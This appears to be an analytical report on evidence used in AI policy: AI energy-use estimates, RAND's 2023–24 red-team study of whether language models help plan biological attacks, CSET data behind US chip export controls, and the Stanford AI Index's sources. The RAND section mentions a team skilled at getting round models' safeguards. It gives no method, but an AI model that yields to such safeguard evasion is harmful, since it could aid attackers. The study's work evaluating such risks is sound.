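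Later figures are close to Epoch's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours in passing in a June 2025 blog post, which Willison (2025) quotes. Google reported 0.24 for its median Gemini prompt in May 2025, after electricity use per prompt fell 33-fold in a year. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study in *Joule*, found a median of 0.31, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60.

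Officials have largely adopted the companies' figures. The ITU report uses Altman's 0.34 watt-hours per query, including his comparison with an oven running for "a little over one second". Ritchie reports in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the IEA quotes the OpenAI and Google figures. These figures have replaced the old overestimate. They come from companies with an interest in low numbers, but the independent estimates make them believable.

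The tenfold correction matters a lot for advice to individuals but much less for the grid. The ITU quotes a calculation that someone who sends 100 messages every day, at 0.2 watt-hours each, uses about 7 kilowatt-hours a year. At 3 watt-hours each, the total would be 110 kilowatt-hours, or about 1% of an average American household's electricity. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Ten times as much would still be about 8%.

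The new figure can mislead too. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a short message to a free chatbot, twice Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 0.3, because the 0.6 includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that queries had become less efficient. Epoch AI also warned in 2025 that long inputs and reasoning models could use substantially more than 0.3 watt-hours. The IEA now says that video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, and that these uses are growing quickly. A ministry that multiplied 0.3 watt-hours by the number of users would get a reassuring total that leaves out most of the growth it has to plan for.

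## What did RAND's studies of AI and biological attacks find, and how were they reported to government?

RAND's best-known work on AI and biological weapons is a red-team experiment in which researchers played attackers. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest ran it in the summer of 2023 and reported on it twice under the same main title. Many people took the first report, published in October 2023, as a warning. In the second, published in January 2024, Mouton and his colleagues found that teams with an AI model did no better than teams without one.

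The interim report came out two weeks before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In RAND's web summary, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the researchers find that AI "can generate concerning text" but leave its effect on real attacks to future research. They also suggest that AI could supply the information past attackers lacked, which was a reason for doing the experiment rather than one of its findings.

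Only the final report includes a comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested for uplift, meaning how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, and found no statistically significant difference. They now call the October document a "methodology report", although RAND's web page had presented it as containing preliminary findings.

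The two reports are compatible, because a chatbot can produce alarming text and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have found the same text. But officials who see only one report would favor very different policies depending on which one they see.

### How the exercise worked

The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company. Each scenario set out the attacker's aims, target and resources. For each scenario, three teams of three people, which RAND calls red cells, each wrote a full plan. One team had only the internet, another also had a language model that RAND calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and LLM B. In total, four teams worked without a model and eight with one. RAND withheld the models' names so that readers wouldn't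 draw conclusions about particular products.

Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. The teams could use only English-language sources and could not use the dark web. RAND aimed to give each red cell a strategist, someone with a biology background and someone who knew language models well. Three extra teams brought the total to 15 teams and 45 people, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

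Eight experts, four for biology and four for security, scored the plans on a 9-point scale, where 1 to 3 means untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. They first scored separately, then met for two days, during which those who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained why and everyone scored again. Two experts worked for RAND and two for Gryphon, so half the judges came from the organisations that supplied the players. That would bias the comparison only if these judges favoured teams with or without a model, but a fully outside panel would have removed the doubt.

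An attack needs both the biology and the operation to work, so RAND combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

### The scores

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
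| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points worse than the four without. RAND compared the groups with a t-test, which sets the gap between two averages against the scatter of the individual scores, and got a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such experiments, far above the usual 5% cut-off. No team's plan reached the satisfactory range.

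Neither model on its own made a statistically significant difference. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The chat logs and debriefings give some idea why. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers.

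The three extra teams all worked on scenario 3. Two of them, the "crimson" cells, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Each used a model, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores of the 15 teams. Governments worry most about this group because they usually fear that AI will help people who lack expertise. But RAND had no crimson team with only the internet, so nobody can tell whether, or how much, the models helped.

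RAND added the third team, the "black" cell, after noticing that others were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at getting round models' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the best result. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to careful reading of published research, not to the model. The score is a little inflated because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the joint meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave it at about 4.7, still better than every other team but one.

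RAND concluded from the extra teams that who is on a team matters more than whether the team has a model. I find that convincing, but it also points to the study's main weakness, because if skill varies so much between teams, comparing four teams with eight is a poor way to measure the effect of anything else.

### What twelve teams can show

A result with no significant difference can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect it. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 on the scale, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams.

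A t-test of the twelve published scores, without assuming equal variance in the two groups, reproduces RAND's p-value of 0.64. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from 1.25 points worse to 0.80 points better. The data are therefore evidence against a very large benefit for teams like these, but not against a moderate one. The upper end of the interval would be an improvement of nearly a quarter on an average of 3.52.

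Even the claim about detecting a change of 1.0 is weaker than it sounds. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find an effect that really exists. With this much scatter, a gap of about 1.0 is the smallest that would count as significant. Suppose a model really does improve plans by exactly 1.0 point, and RAND runs the experiment a hundred times. By luck, the measured gap will come out above 1.0 about half the time and below it the other half, so around 50 of the hundred studies would report no significant difference. For other sizes of effect, the chances are roughly these:

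| True improvement from the model | Chance that twelve teams would show it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17% |
| 1.0 point | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 83% |
| 2.0 points | 97% |

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which here would require a true improvement of about 1.4 points. A government worried about a half-point improvement would need a study with about 80 teams to detect it with the same power.

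RAND's estimate of ten times the sample also looks low. With 120 teams and the same scatter, a gap of 0.22 would still have a p-value of about 0.13. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 400 teams, or up to 96,000 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the rate OpenAI paid experts in a similar experiment, that is almost $10 million, excluding the marking of plans. Detecting that gap would be of little use, since in RAND's data it meant that teams with a model scored slightly lower. A better follow-up would first decide how much improvement matters and then recruit enough teams to detect it.

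More teams wouldn't fix the study's other limits. It covered planning, not laboratory work. It used two models from summer 2023, with their safeguards in place and without fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Mouton and colleagues also note that their players may not have known enough to imitate real attackers, and that the format may have kept any team from writing a workable plan. Either problem would produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

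Their third explanation is that biological attacks are very hard. They note that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a global database used a biological weapon, and that the median death toll was zero. The report gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but it is 0.017 percent, about 170 times higher. The error doesn't affect the experiment, and the share is tiny either way, but at least four reviewers whom RAND thanks by name missed it.

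### OpenAI's similar experiment

OpenAI published its own study of GPT-4 at about the same time. Walsh (2024) compared it with RAND's in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. OpenAI's participants worked alone, not in teams, and all used the same scenario, so one or two people could mark about a hundred answers. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Critics objected to a statistical correction that OpenAI had applied. According to Walsh, OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without it. When researchers run many tests, some can look significant by luck. With ten independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. In most medical research a false alarm is the worse mistake,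 since it can put a useless drug on the market. In a test for dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be worse, so there is a good case for the looser standard.

Walsh also criticised how both studies turned written answers into numbers. In OpenAI's scoring, a participant who got an early step wrong received no credit for later steps, even correct ones. RAND's low scores could likewise hide the quite different reasons why plans failed. A government deciding where to put safeguards would learn more from those reasons than from the average score.

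### From "no significant difference" to "not capable"

Mouton and colleagues end their report by saying that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its publicity. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter item from the day the report came out, described existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", though it added that research should continue as models improve. Walsh quotes an equally strong conclusion from RAND's release and calls it a possible overstatement because the experiment only tested planning.

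The report itself encouraged this reading. Its first key finding is that attack planning "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", which is a claim about what models can do. The experiment measured whether teams with models did better than teams without them, and with so few teams it couldn't exclude a moderate gain. The wording got firmer as it travelled:

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Final report, conclusions | "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk" |
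| Final report, key findings | "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans" |
| RAND's newsletter | "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" |
| RAND's conclusion, as Walsh quotes it | "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" |

Press coverage followed whichever report was new. In October 2023, Impakter, an online magazine, opened its article by saying that RAND's researchers had shown AI could help carry out a biological attack, but it also included their caution that the findings didn't yet give a full picture of the real-world impact. In January 2024, DailyAI, a news site, called it "comforting" that no team had written a workable plan, but it also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap in knowledge that current models couldn't. Anyone who read either article to the end would have been fairly well informed,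 but documents that repeated only the headline caused problems.

### The senators' letter of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent their colleagues a proposal for regulating the most advanced AI models (U.S. Senate, 2024). It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to show that they had safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and then get a licence before release.

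The senators support the biological part by citing findings from RAND, among others, that some models could produce outputs that would help with a biological attack. The footnote cites the interim report of October 2023, although the final report had been out for almost twelve weeks by the date of the letter. It gives 18 December 2023 as the last visit to RAND's page, five weeks before the final report came out, while many of the other footnotes give dates in February 2024. The senators' staff seem to have checked other sources again but not this one, which probably explains the outdated citation.

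The sentence is still true if read narrowly, since the final report also found that the models produced troubling text. The senators concede that much of this information is already online for a determined person. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that the danger grows when one tool gathers the knowledge and non-experts can get it by asking simple questions. For the final report, RAND gave eight teams such a tool. They did no better than the teams with a search engine, and the least expert teams did worst. This doesn't refute the senators, because the study had no internet-only team of novices. But it is evidence against their argument, and they should have addressed it.

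The letter also makes the evidence look broader than it was. The senators list RAND and Gryphon Scientific as separate sources, although Gryphon helped to design RAND's study and supplied 18 of its 45 players. Elsewhere they cite testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that advanced models could create extreme risks to national security. The footnote names the witness, Jeff Alstott, but not his employer. Alstott directed the RAND centre whose work included the biological study, and the final report thanks him for overseeing it. The three apparent sources therefore came from at most two groups, which had worked together.

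This does not mean the licensing proposal was wrong. It concerned future models above a threshold that no known model had reached in April 2024, and Mouton and colleagues say their finding may not last. The senators would have made a stronger argument if they had cited the final report and argued that waiting for a positive result would be too late.

### The 2024 report on open-weight models

Three months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, made the opposite mistake. Executive Order 14110 had asked it to assess models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict such models for now, according to MeriTalk, a news site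 on government technology.

In the *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA's staff write that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with what is on the internet. The passage covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. RAND had tested only biology, using two models that were about a year old by then, and couldn't rule out a moderate uplift even for those.

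The sentence doesn't cite RAND either. Its only footnote gives a "counterpoint", AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so the chapter's strongest claim has no supporting evidence attached. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the agency's statement, a few paragraphs earlier, that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can find elsewhere. The earlier statement is the better summary of the evidence.

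The agency cites RAND's final report five times in the chapter, for these points:

| NTIA's point | Does RAND's study support it? |
|---|---|
| It is hard to monitor people who modify an open model privately | No. The study didn't look at this |
| Fine-tuning an open model could add to the risk | No. RAND tested no fine-tuned models |
| It is unclear how much open models reveal beyond closed models and search engines | Partly. RAND compared two unnamed models with the internet |
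| Earlier evaluations may not cover every model | Yes |
| Making a weapon takes expertise and equipment as well as information | RAND argues this, but tested only planning |

The first two citations matter most, because the main difference between open and closed models is that anyone can modify open ones. Mouton and colleagues list fine-tuned models and models without safeguards among the things they did not examine, but a reader who sees RAND in the footnotes would think that RAND had studied the question the agency was asked.

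The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) also warned NTIA that the biological abilities of current models are a poor guide to those of future ones. In an example that NTIA quotes in a footnote, the Center said that someone had fine-tuned Evo, an open model trained on DNA, with new biological data less than a month after its release. A safety test of an open model on the day of release therefore covers only the first version.

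The agency's recommendation didn't depend on uplift being zero. Its staff expected that future models might pose risks, and monitoring is a reasonable response to uncertain evidence. A flat statement that no model offers uplift is still risky, because if later tests found an effect in a model that was already public, the government couldn't recall it.

### Newer models

The models in RAND's experiment are now very old. METR's time horizons, which cover software but not biology, have since grown from a few minutes to about a working week. A null result from the earlier period does not necessarily hold for the later one.

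RAND's own researchers have since argued that it doesn't. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that the models of 2024 could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. They want better benchmarks, built around the tasks an attacker would have to complete, but doubt that benchmarks alone would prevent a catastrophe.

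This reverses RAND's earlier message but doesn't refute its earlier result, because the models and the method are both different. Brent and McKelvey argue from examples of what the models can do. Examples can show that a model gives relevant guidance, but measuring how much better people do with the model than without it takes a comparison group, which was the main advance of the January 2024 report over the interim one.

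The disagreement is largely about what stops people from making biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory stage to be harder than planning, and NTIA's staff also stress physical skill and equipment. If they are right, even a very knowledgeable model could add little to the risk. But if a model can talk an unskilled person through problems as they come up, it replaces some of that skill, and whether the same facts are already online is the wrong question. Counting facts in chat logs can't decide between these views. The most direct test would give novices harmless laboratory work, assign some of them at random to use a model, and compare the success rates of the two groups.

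Benchmarks are cheaper, and governments can repeat them for every new model, which they can't do with a seven-week study of 45 people. In another RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested software that marks models' written instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that a model could give relevant instructions, but they say the software needs more rigorous checks before anyone draws firm conclusions from it, partly because it is hard to write marking rules that capture the order and clarity of the steps. Even a perfect marker would measure only the quality of the instructions, not whether a beginner could follow them.

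By August 2026 RAND had moved on to what governments should do. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a new RAND study that sets out nine strategies against a range of actors who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. The study treats the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable. An official who still quotes the January 2024 result as RAND's view of AI and biological weapons is well out of date.

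## What part did Georgetown CSET's data play in US export controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China and has usually refused to grant one. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes this as denial "by default". In the two years before the rule, Georgetown's CSET mapped the chip industry and listed what the Chinese military was buying, and several of its staff went to work for the government. The documents do not support crediting CSET with the policy. Official bodies cite its work on chip-making tools, but the only evidence linking its purchasing records to the chip rule is that the two resemble each other, that the records came shortly before the rule, and that CSET staff joined the government.

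### What CSET compiled

CSET's analysts mostly gather information that others have published and sort it to answer a policy question. Four of their collections matter here:

| Collection | Raw material | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply chain | Company and market data | Which countries make the tools and inputs China needs? |
| Chinese military purchases | Notices from military units and state-owned defence companies | What AI is the military buying, and from whom? |
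| Doctoral graduates | Education statistics | Which country trains more scientists and engineers? |
| Stay rates | A US government survey | Do foreign researchers remain in the United States? |

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) split chip production into steps and identified which countries' firms supply each one. American firms contributed 39% of the total value, and firms from allied and partner countries another 53%. For export controls, these totals matter less than the bottlenecks, the steps where one or two countries supply nearly everything, such as lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) used this analysis to make policy recommendations.

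### How CSET read the military's purchases

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, used notices that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Some notices ask for bids and others announce a winner. The researchers narrowed them down in steps:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All notices | 66,207 |
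| Awards of equipment contracts | 21,086 |
| Awards open to the public | 18,354 |
| Contract name includes one of 14 keywords | 523 |
| Researchers judged the contract to concern AI | 343 |

The keywords included "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "prediction". They also matched contracts for factory machinery and military education, so the researchers removed 180 contracts by hand. They kept off-the-shelf drones and automatic weather monitoring but dropped "intelligent welding systems". They also kept a project on algorithms for how deep a projectile penetrates but dropped one on prediction methods for gas turbines, and the reason for treating those two differently is unclear. Counting all 523 contracts would raise AI's share of the public awards only from 1.9% to 2.8%, so these choices don't affect the finding that AI was a small part of what the military bought.

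The researchers then sorted the 343 contracts into seven uses, such as autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis, plus "Other". They checked their labels with Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Elicit learned from their labels for some contracts and then labelled others. Its labels matched theirs half the time, rising to 62% after one researcher reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. This is a weak check, partly because Elicit learned from the researchers' own labels, so the breakdown by use is less certain than the total.

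Secrecy causes the largest gap in the data. About a quarter of all the notices were classified, and Fedasiuk and colleagues expected the military's biggest AI projects to be among the missing contracts. The AI contracts with a listed price averaged only $240,000. Contracts whose names contained none of the 14 keywords also went uncounted. CSET posted the raw award data publicly on GitHub, so others can check the work.

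CSET's estimate that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI is much shakier than its counts. It multiplies the equipment budget, about $86 billion or 41% of defence spending, by the 1.9% of contracts that concerned AI. This assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the number of contracts. The 205 AI contracts with a listed price add up to about $49 million over eight months, or some $74 million a year. The 1.9% also combines different kinds of buyers, and state-owned companies and research institutes awarded most of the contracts. Among the PLA's own service branches the share was 5%, which would give $4.3 billion. CSET calls its figure a floor, but the data can't show how far above it the true total is.

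Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military, mostly private companies founded after 2010. Their finding most relevant to export controls is that only 8% of these suppliers appeared on US export-control or sanctions lists. Export controls that name individual companies would have missed the other 92%, although many of those companies may have sold nothing that depended on American technology.

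### The documented citations

CSET's clearest route into policy was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. In its final report of March 2021, the commission proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly refuse to sell China advanced lithography machines. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) cites Khan's policy brief as the source for which machines can make which chips, and for other tools that governments might restrict later. The same chapter cites at least four more CSET papers, on Chinese recruitment of scientists and access to foreign technology.

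CSET didn't originate the idea of restricting lithography. In 2019, more than a year before Khan's brief, the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme-ultraviolet machine, the most advanced type, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to another of the Commission's notes. Khan's work probably mattered more for the Commission's proposal to include an older type, argon fluoride immersion machines, because the note explaining what those machines can do cites only Khan. The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls on immersion machines in 2023.

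Official advisers were still using this work in 2024, when the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* listed two CSET briefs on chips among the earlier reports it drew on.

The Commission recommended much weaker measures on the chips themselves than the government later imposed. It wanted American companies to certify that high-end AI chips would not be used for mass surveillance and to report their sales to China. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could cause "substantial damage" to the American industry. Its report is therefore a documented step towards the controls on tools, but not towards the near-ban on advanced chips.

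### The rule of October 2022

In June 2022, four months before the rule, CSET analysts returned to the 2020 purchasing records to look for AI chips. CSET's *Silicon Twist* reports 24 public contracts for 97 chips, nearly all of them American designs. The analysts found no orders for high-end chips designed by Chinese companies. They argued that the United States couldn't keep chips from China's military by restricting particular buyers, since the military often bought through universities and private companies. CSET suggested controls "based on the physical and technical characteristics of chips".

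The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, did something similar in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule created a new category for chips above a certain performance and required a licence to send them to any buyer in China, with a presumption of refusal. The Bureau also complained that China's merging of civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which goods were for military use.

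The resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. CSET's earlier overview, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, explains that the United States already restricted some chip technologies for all Chinese buyers, although it approved most licences. Controlling goods by their features was therefore not new, and the big change was that officials would now refuse licences. CSET's analysts had also said that such controls would need allies' support to be effective, but the Bureau went ahead alone. In the background section, where the Bureau explains its reasons, it quotes a 2021 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies and cites its own earlier notices, but not CSET. Officials with access to secret intelligence may not have needed public purchase notices to know what the Chinese military was buying.

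Journalists connected CSET's data to the export controls more readily. Nikkei Asia used the military-purchasing finding in its story on chip rules, according to CSET's *U.S. tightens chip export rules to China, hitting Nvidia and AMD*. A reader could easily assume that a finding in such a story was one of the government's reasons for the rules.

### Later changes to the controls

The controls have changed repeatedly since. After the first rule, Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to China, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that republishes policy papers. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule a year later, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) names some of the sources it used. The Bureau had received 43 public comments and worked "extensively" with its technical advisory committees on the performance limits. The committees include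 industry experts, so the documented outside advice on where to set the limits came partly from the companies that the rule restricts.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Simpler performance limits; licences needed for many more countries |
| December 2024 | New controls on foreign-made products and chip-making equipment |
| January 2025 | Extra checks on the makers of advanced chips; a worldwide licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Framework |
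| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration restricts Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, drops the Diffusion Framework, then allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | The administration opens a route to license Nvidia's H200 for China |

The H200 has more memory than the H100, which the United States had refused to let Nvidia sell to China. By early 2026, then, the government was prepared to license the H200 for sale to China, even as CSET was warning that some weaker chips were appearing in Chinese military notices. Members of Congress proposed dozens of bills to tighten the controls, but none had passed by April.

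### The people who moved

Jason Matheny's career connects most of these institutions. CSET names him as its founding director, and NSCAI's *Final Report* lists him among the fifteen commissioners, so the Commission was not wholly independent of CSET when it cited CSET's work. He joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, then left to lead RAND in July 2022, three months before the chip rule. He was leading RAND when it ran its study of AI and biological attacks.

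Other CSET staff also moved into government. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow, led technology work at the National Security Council from 2021 and was still there when the rule came out. Khan later worked at the Council and the Commerce Department. CSET lists another analyst, Will Hunt, as on leave to advise the Commerce Department on policy, under an arrangement that lets agencies borrow university staff.

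People who move into government can use data and arguments they already know without citing them, so a missing citation doesn't rule out influence. But governments also hire people who already agree with them, so the staff moves don't show that CSET's data changed a decision. They do show that people who could use CSET's work were familiar with it. Drafting records or interviews with the officials involved could settle the question.

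### Did the controls work as the data implied?

Controls on all sales to China seem to have made American chips harder for the Chinese military to get without cutting off its supply. They should have cut it off if the military depended on those chips and Chinese firms offered no substitute. Costello (2026), in a study for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records and found that restricted Nvidia chips kept appearing in military notices after successive rounds of controls. The sellers belonged to a network of 374 companies and other bodies, including shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* counts about 500 cases of military units seeking such chips since 2019, so some of the cases came before the controls.

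In a recent CSET paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick give similar evidence. They describe a military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025, more than two years after the United States restricted them. Another unit wanted to rent computing time on Nvidia A100 or V100 chips, and controls on shipping chips don't cover such rentals. Both examples come from requests for bids, which show what the buyers wanted and thought they could get, but not what arrived.

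Chinese chips have become a more serious alternative. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records, but McFaul and Bresnick report that many recent notices require domestic technology. The Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips. In 2023, SMIC was making a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, which fits the Commission's warning that immersion machines could make advanced chips.

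Analysts disagree about whether the controls caused this shift, even within CSIS. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American restrictions "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American chip-making tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China set out to end its dependence long before the controls. Both can be right, because the controls may have sped up an existing plan. That would still be a drawback of the controls, and the purchasing data gave no warning of it because they covered only what the military was buying in 2020.

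### How much can 24 contracts show?

Most of the objections to relying on the purchasing records are limits that CSET admits. The chip study found 24 relevant contracts in eight months of notices. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* reports two more of the analysts' caveats, that nearly 2,000 classified contracts from the same period could also have concerned AI and that nobody could confirm the chips had reached the military. The quantity was also tiny, as Meta used about 165 times as many chips to train Llama 3.1 405B as CSET found in all 24 contracts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes the conclusion, saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but his argument is plausible, and it applies most strongly to the secret projects that the notices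 leave out.

A handful of genuine orders is enough to show the main claim, that some military units wanted American chips, and Huang's general argument doesn't refute it. The claim that the military had no Chinese alternative needs much more evidence. Even if the 24 contracts were a random sample of all the military's chip purchases, finding no Chinese chips among them would be consistent with up to about 12% of purchases being of Chinese chips. They were not a random sample, since a military worried about spying would probably use Chinese chips for its most sensitive work and keep those contracts secret.

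CSET has also studied larger samples. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* uses 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, and a study published in February 2026 uses thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. In 2021 the emphasis was on how many suppliers were young private companies, but eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most awards in 2023–24 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. These findings are compatible, because many small private suppliers can each win only a few contracts.

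Collecting more notices doesn't solve the secrecy problem, because they all come from the part of the system that China makes public. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their records don't allow them "to assess the scale of the PLA's use of U.S.-origin chips". *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is less careful. It calls the 2026 study "unusually direct evidence" of the military's AI investments and of why access to American chips matters. The study directly shows what units asked for, but offers little evidence of how much the chips add to China's military power.

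McFaul and Bresnick now lead with a second argument, that Chinese military units are asking for systems that use commercial models, such as DeepSeek's, which Chinese companies trained on American chips. If so, controls that slow China's civilian AI companies also slow its military, even if smugglers can always supply a laboratory with sixteen chips. This is a stronger case for broad controls than the 2022 one, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are harder to smuggle unnoticed. But it depends on whether the controls hold back Chinese models, which purchase notices can't show.

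### Doctorates and stay rates

CSET's figures on people have had a less direct effect on policy. In 2021 it projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year, against about 40,000 in the United States. Excluding foreign students at American universities raises the ratio to more than three to one, but that comparison makes sense only if those students leave, and other CSET data indicate that most stay. Counting those who stay brings the ratio back to about two to one.

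CSET found that about 77% of the more than 178,000 foreign students who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 were still living there in February 2017. The rate was above 90% for Chinese graduates. The figures come from a National Science Foundation survey that samples about a tenth of past graduates and has more trouble reaching those who have moved abroad. For example, if 70% of graduates stayed, and 70% of them but only half of the leavers answered, the survey would show 77% staying unless corrected. By 2019 the problem was bad enough that CSET's analysts, quoted in OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage*, said they couldn't give reliable rates for individual countries such as China and India.

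The figures were used in the immigration debate to answer fears that foreign students take American knowledge home. Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022) reported them two months after the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying that had drawn accusations of racial profiling. Jack Corrigan, a co-author of the CSET brief, told Axios that the data didn't support the idea that many doctoral students leave, but added that research security was still a concern. Where someone lives is also weak evidence of whether they share research with a foreign government.

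The Commission cited a different part of CSET's talent work, the finding that two thirds of the overseas professional associations that transfer technology to China are outside the United States. That finding supports working with allies. The Commission also proposed case-by-case visa checks on some researchers from designated countries, and green cards for everyone who earns a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university.

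The stay rates suggest that visa checks could be harmful, because most of the people they might turn away would have stayed. The rates also suggest a limit to how many people green cards could add, since only 23% of those 178,000 graduates had left. That is about 41,000 people over sixteen graduating years, or some 2,600 a year. The survey can't count the students who never came because they doubted they would be allowed to stay.

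## Why is the Stanford AI Index a default reference, and where do its numbers come from?

Many of the figures people quote from Stanford's AI Index come from a data firm, a consultancy or Epoch AI. The Index's staff do much less counting than CSET's analysts, who read procurement notices and counted the contracts themselves. Stanford HAI released the ninth edition on 13 April 2026. It is free and, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), 423 pages long.

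Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters, covering research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Sha Sajadieh edits it with a small group of researchers. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International lead its steering committee of academics and people from companies such as Google, Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase.

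Other organisations collected the data behind some of the edition's main findings:

| Finding in the 2026 edition | Who collected the data |
|---|---|
| Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China | Quid, a data firm |
| The United States released 59 "notable" AI models in 2025 and China 35 | Epoch AI |
| 88% of organisations use AI | McKinsey, a consultancy |
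| State-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies | Oxford Insights, a consultancy, with additions by Stanford's staff |

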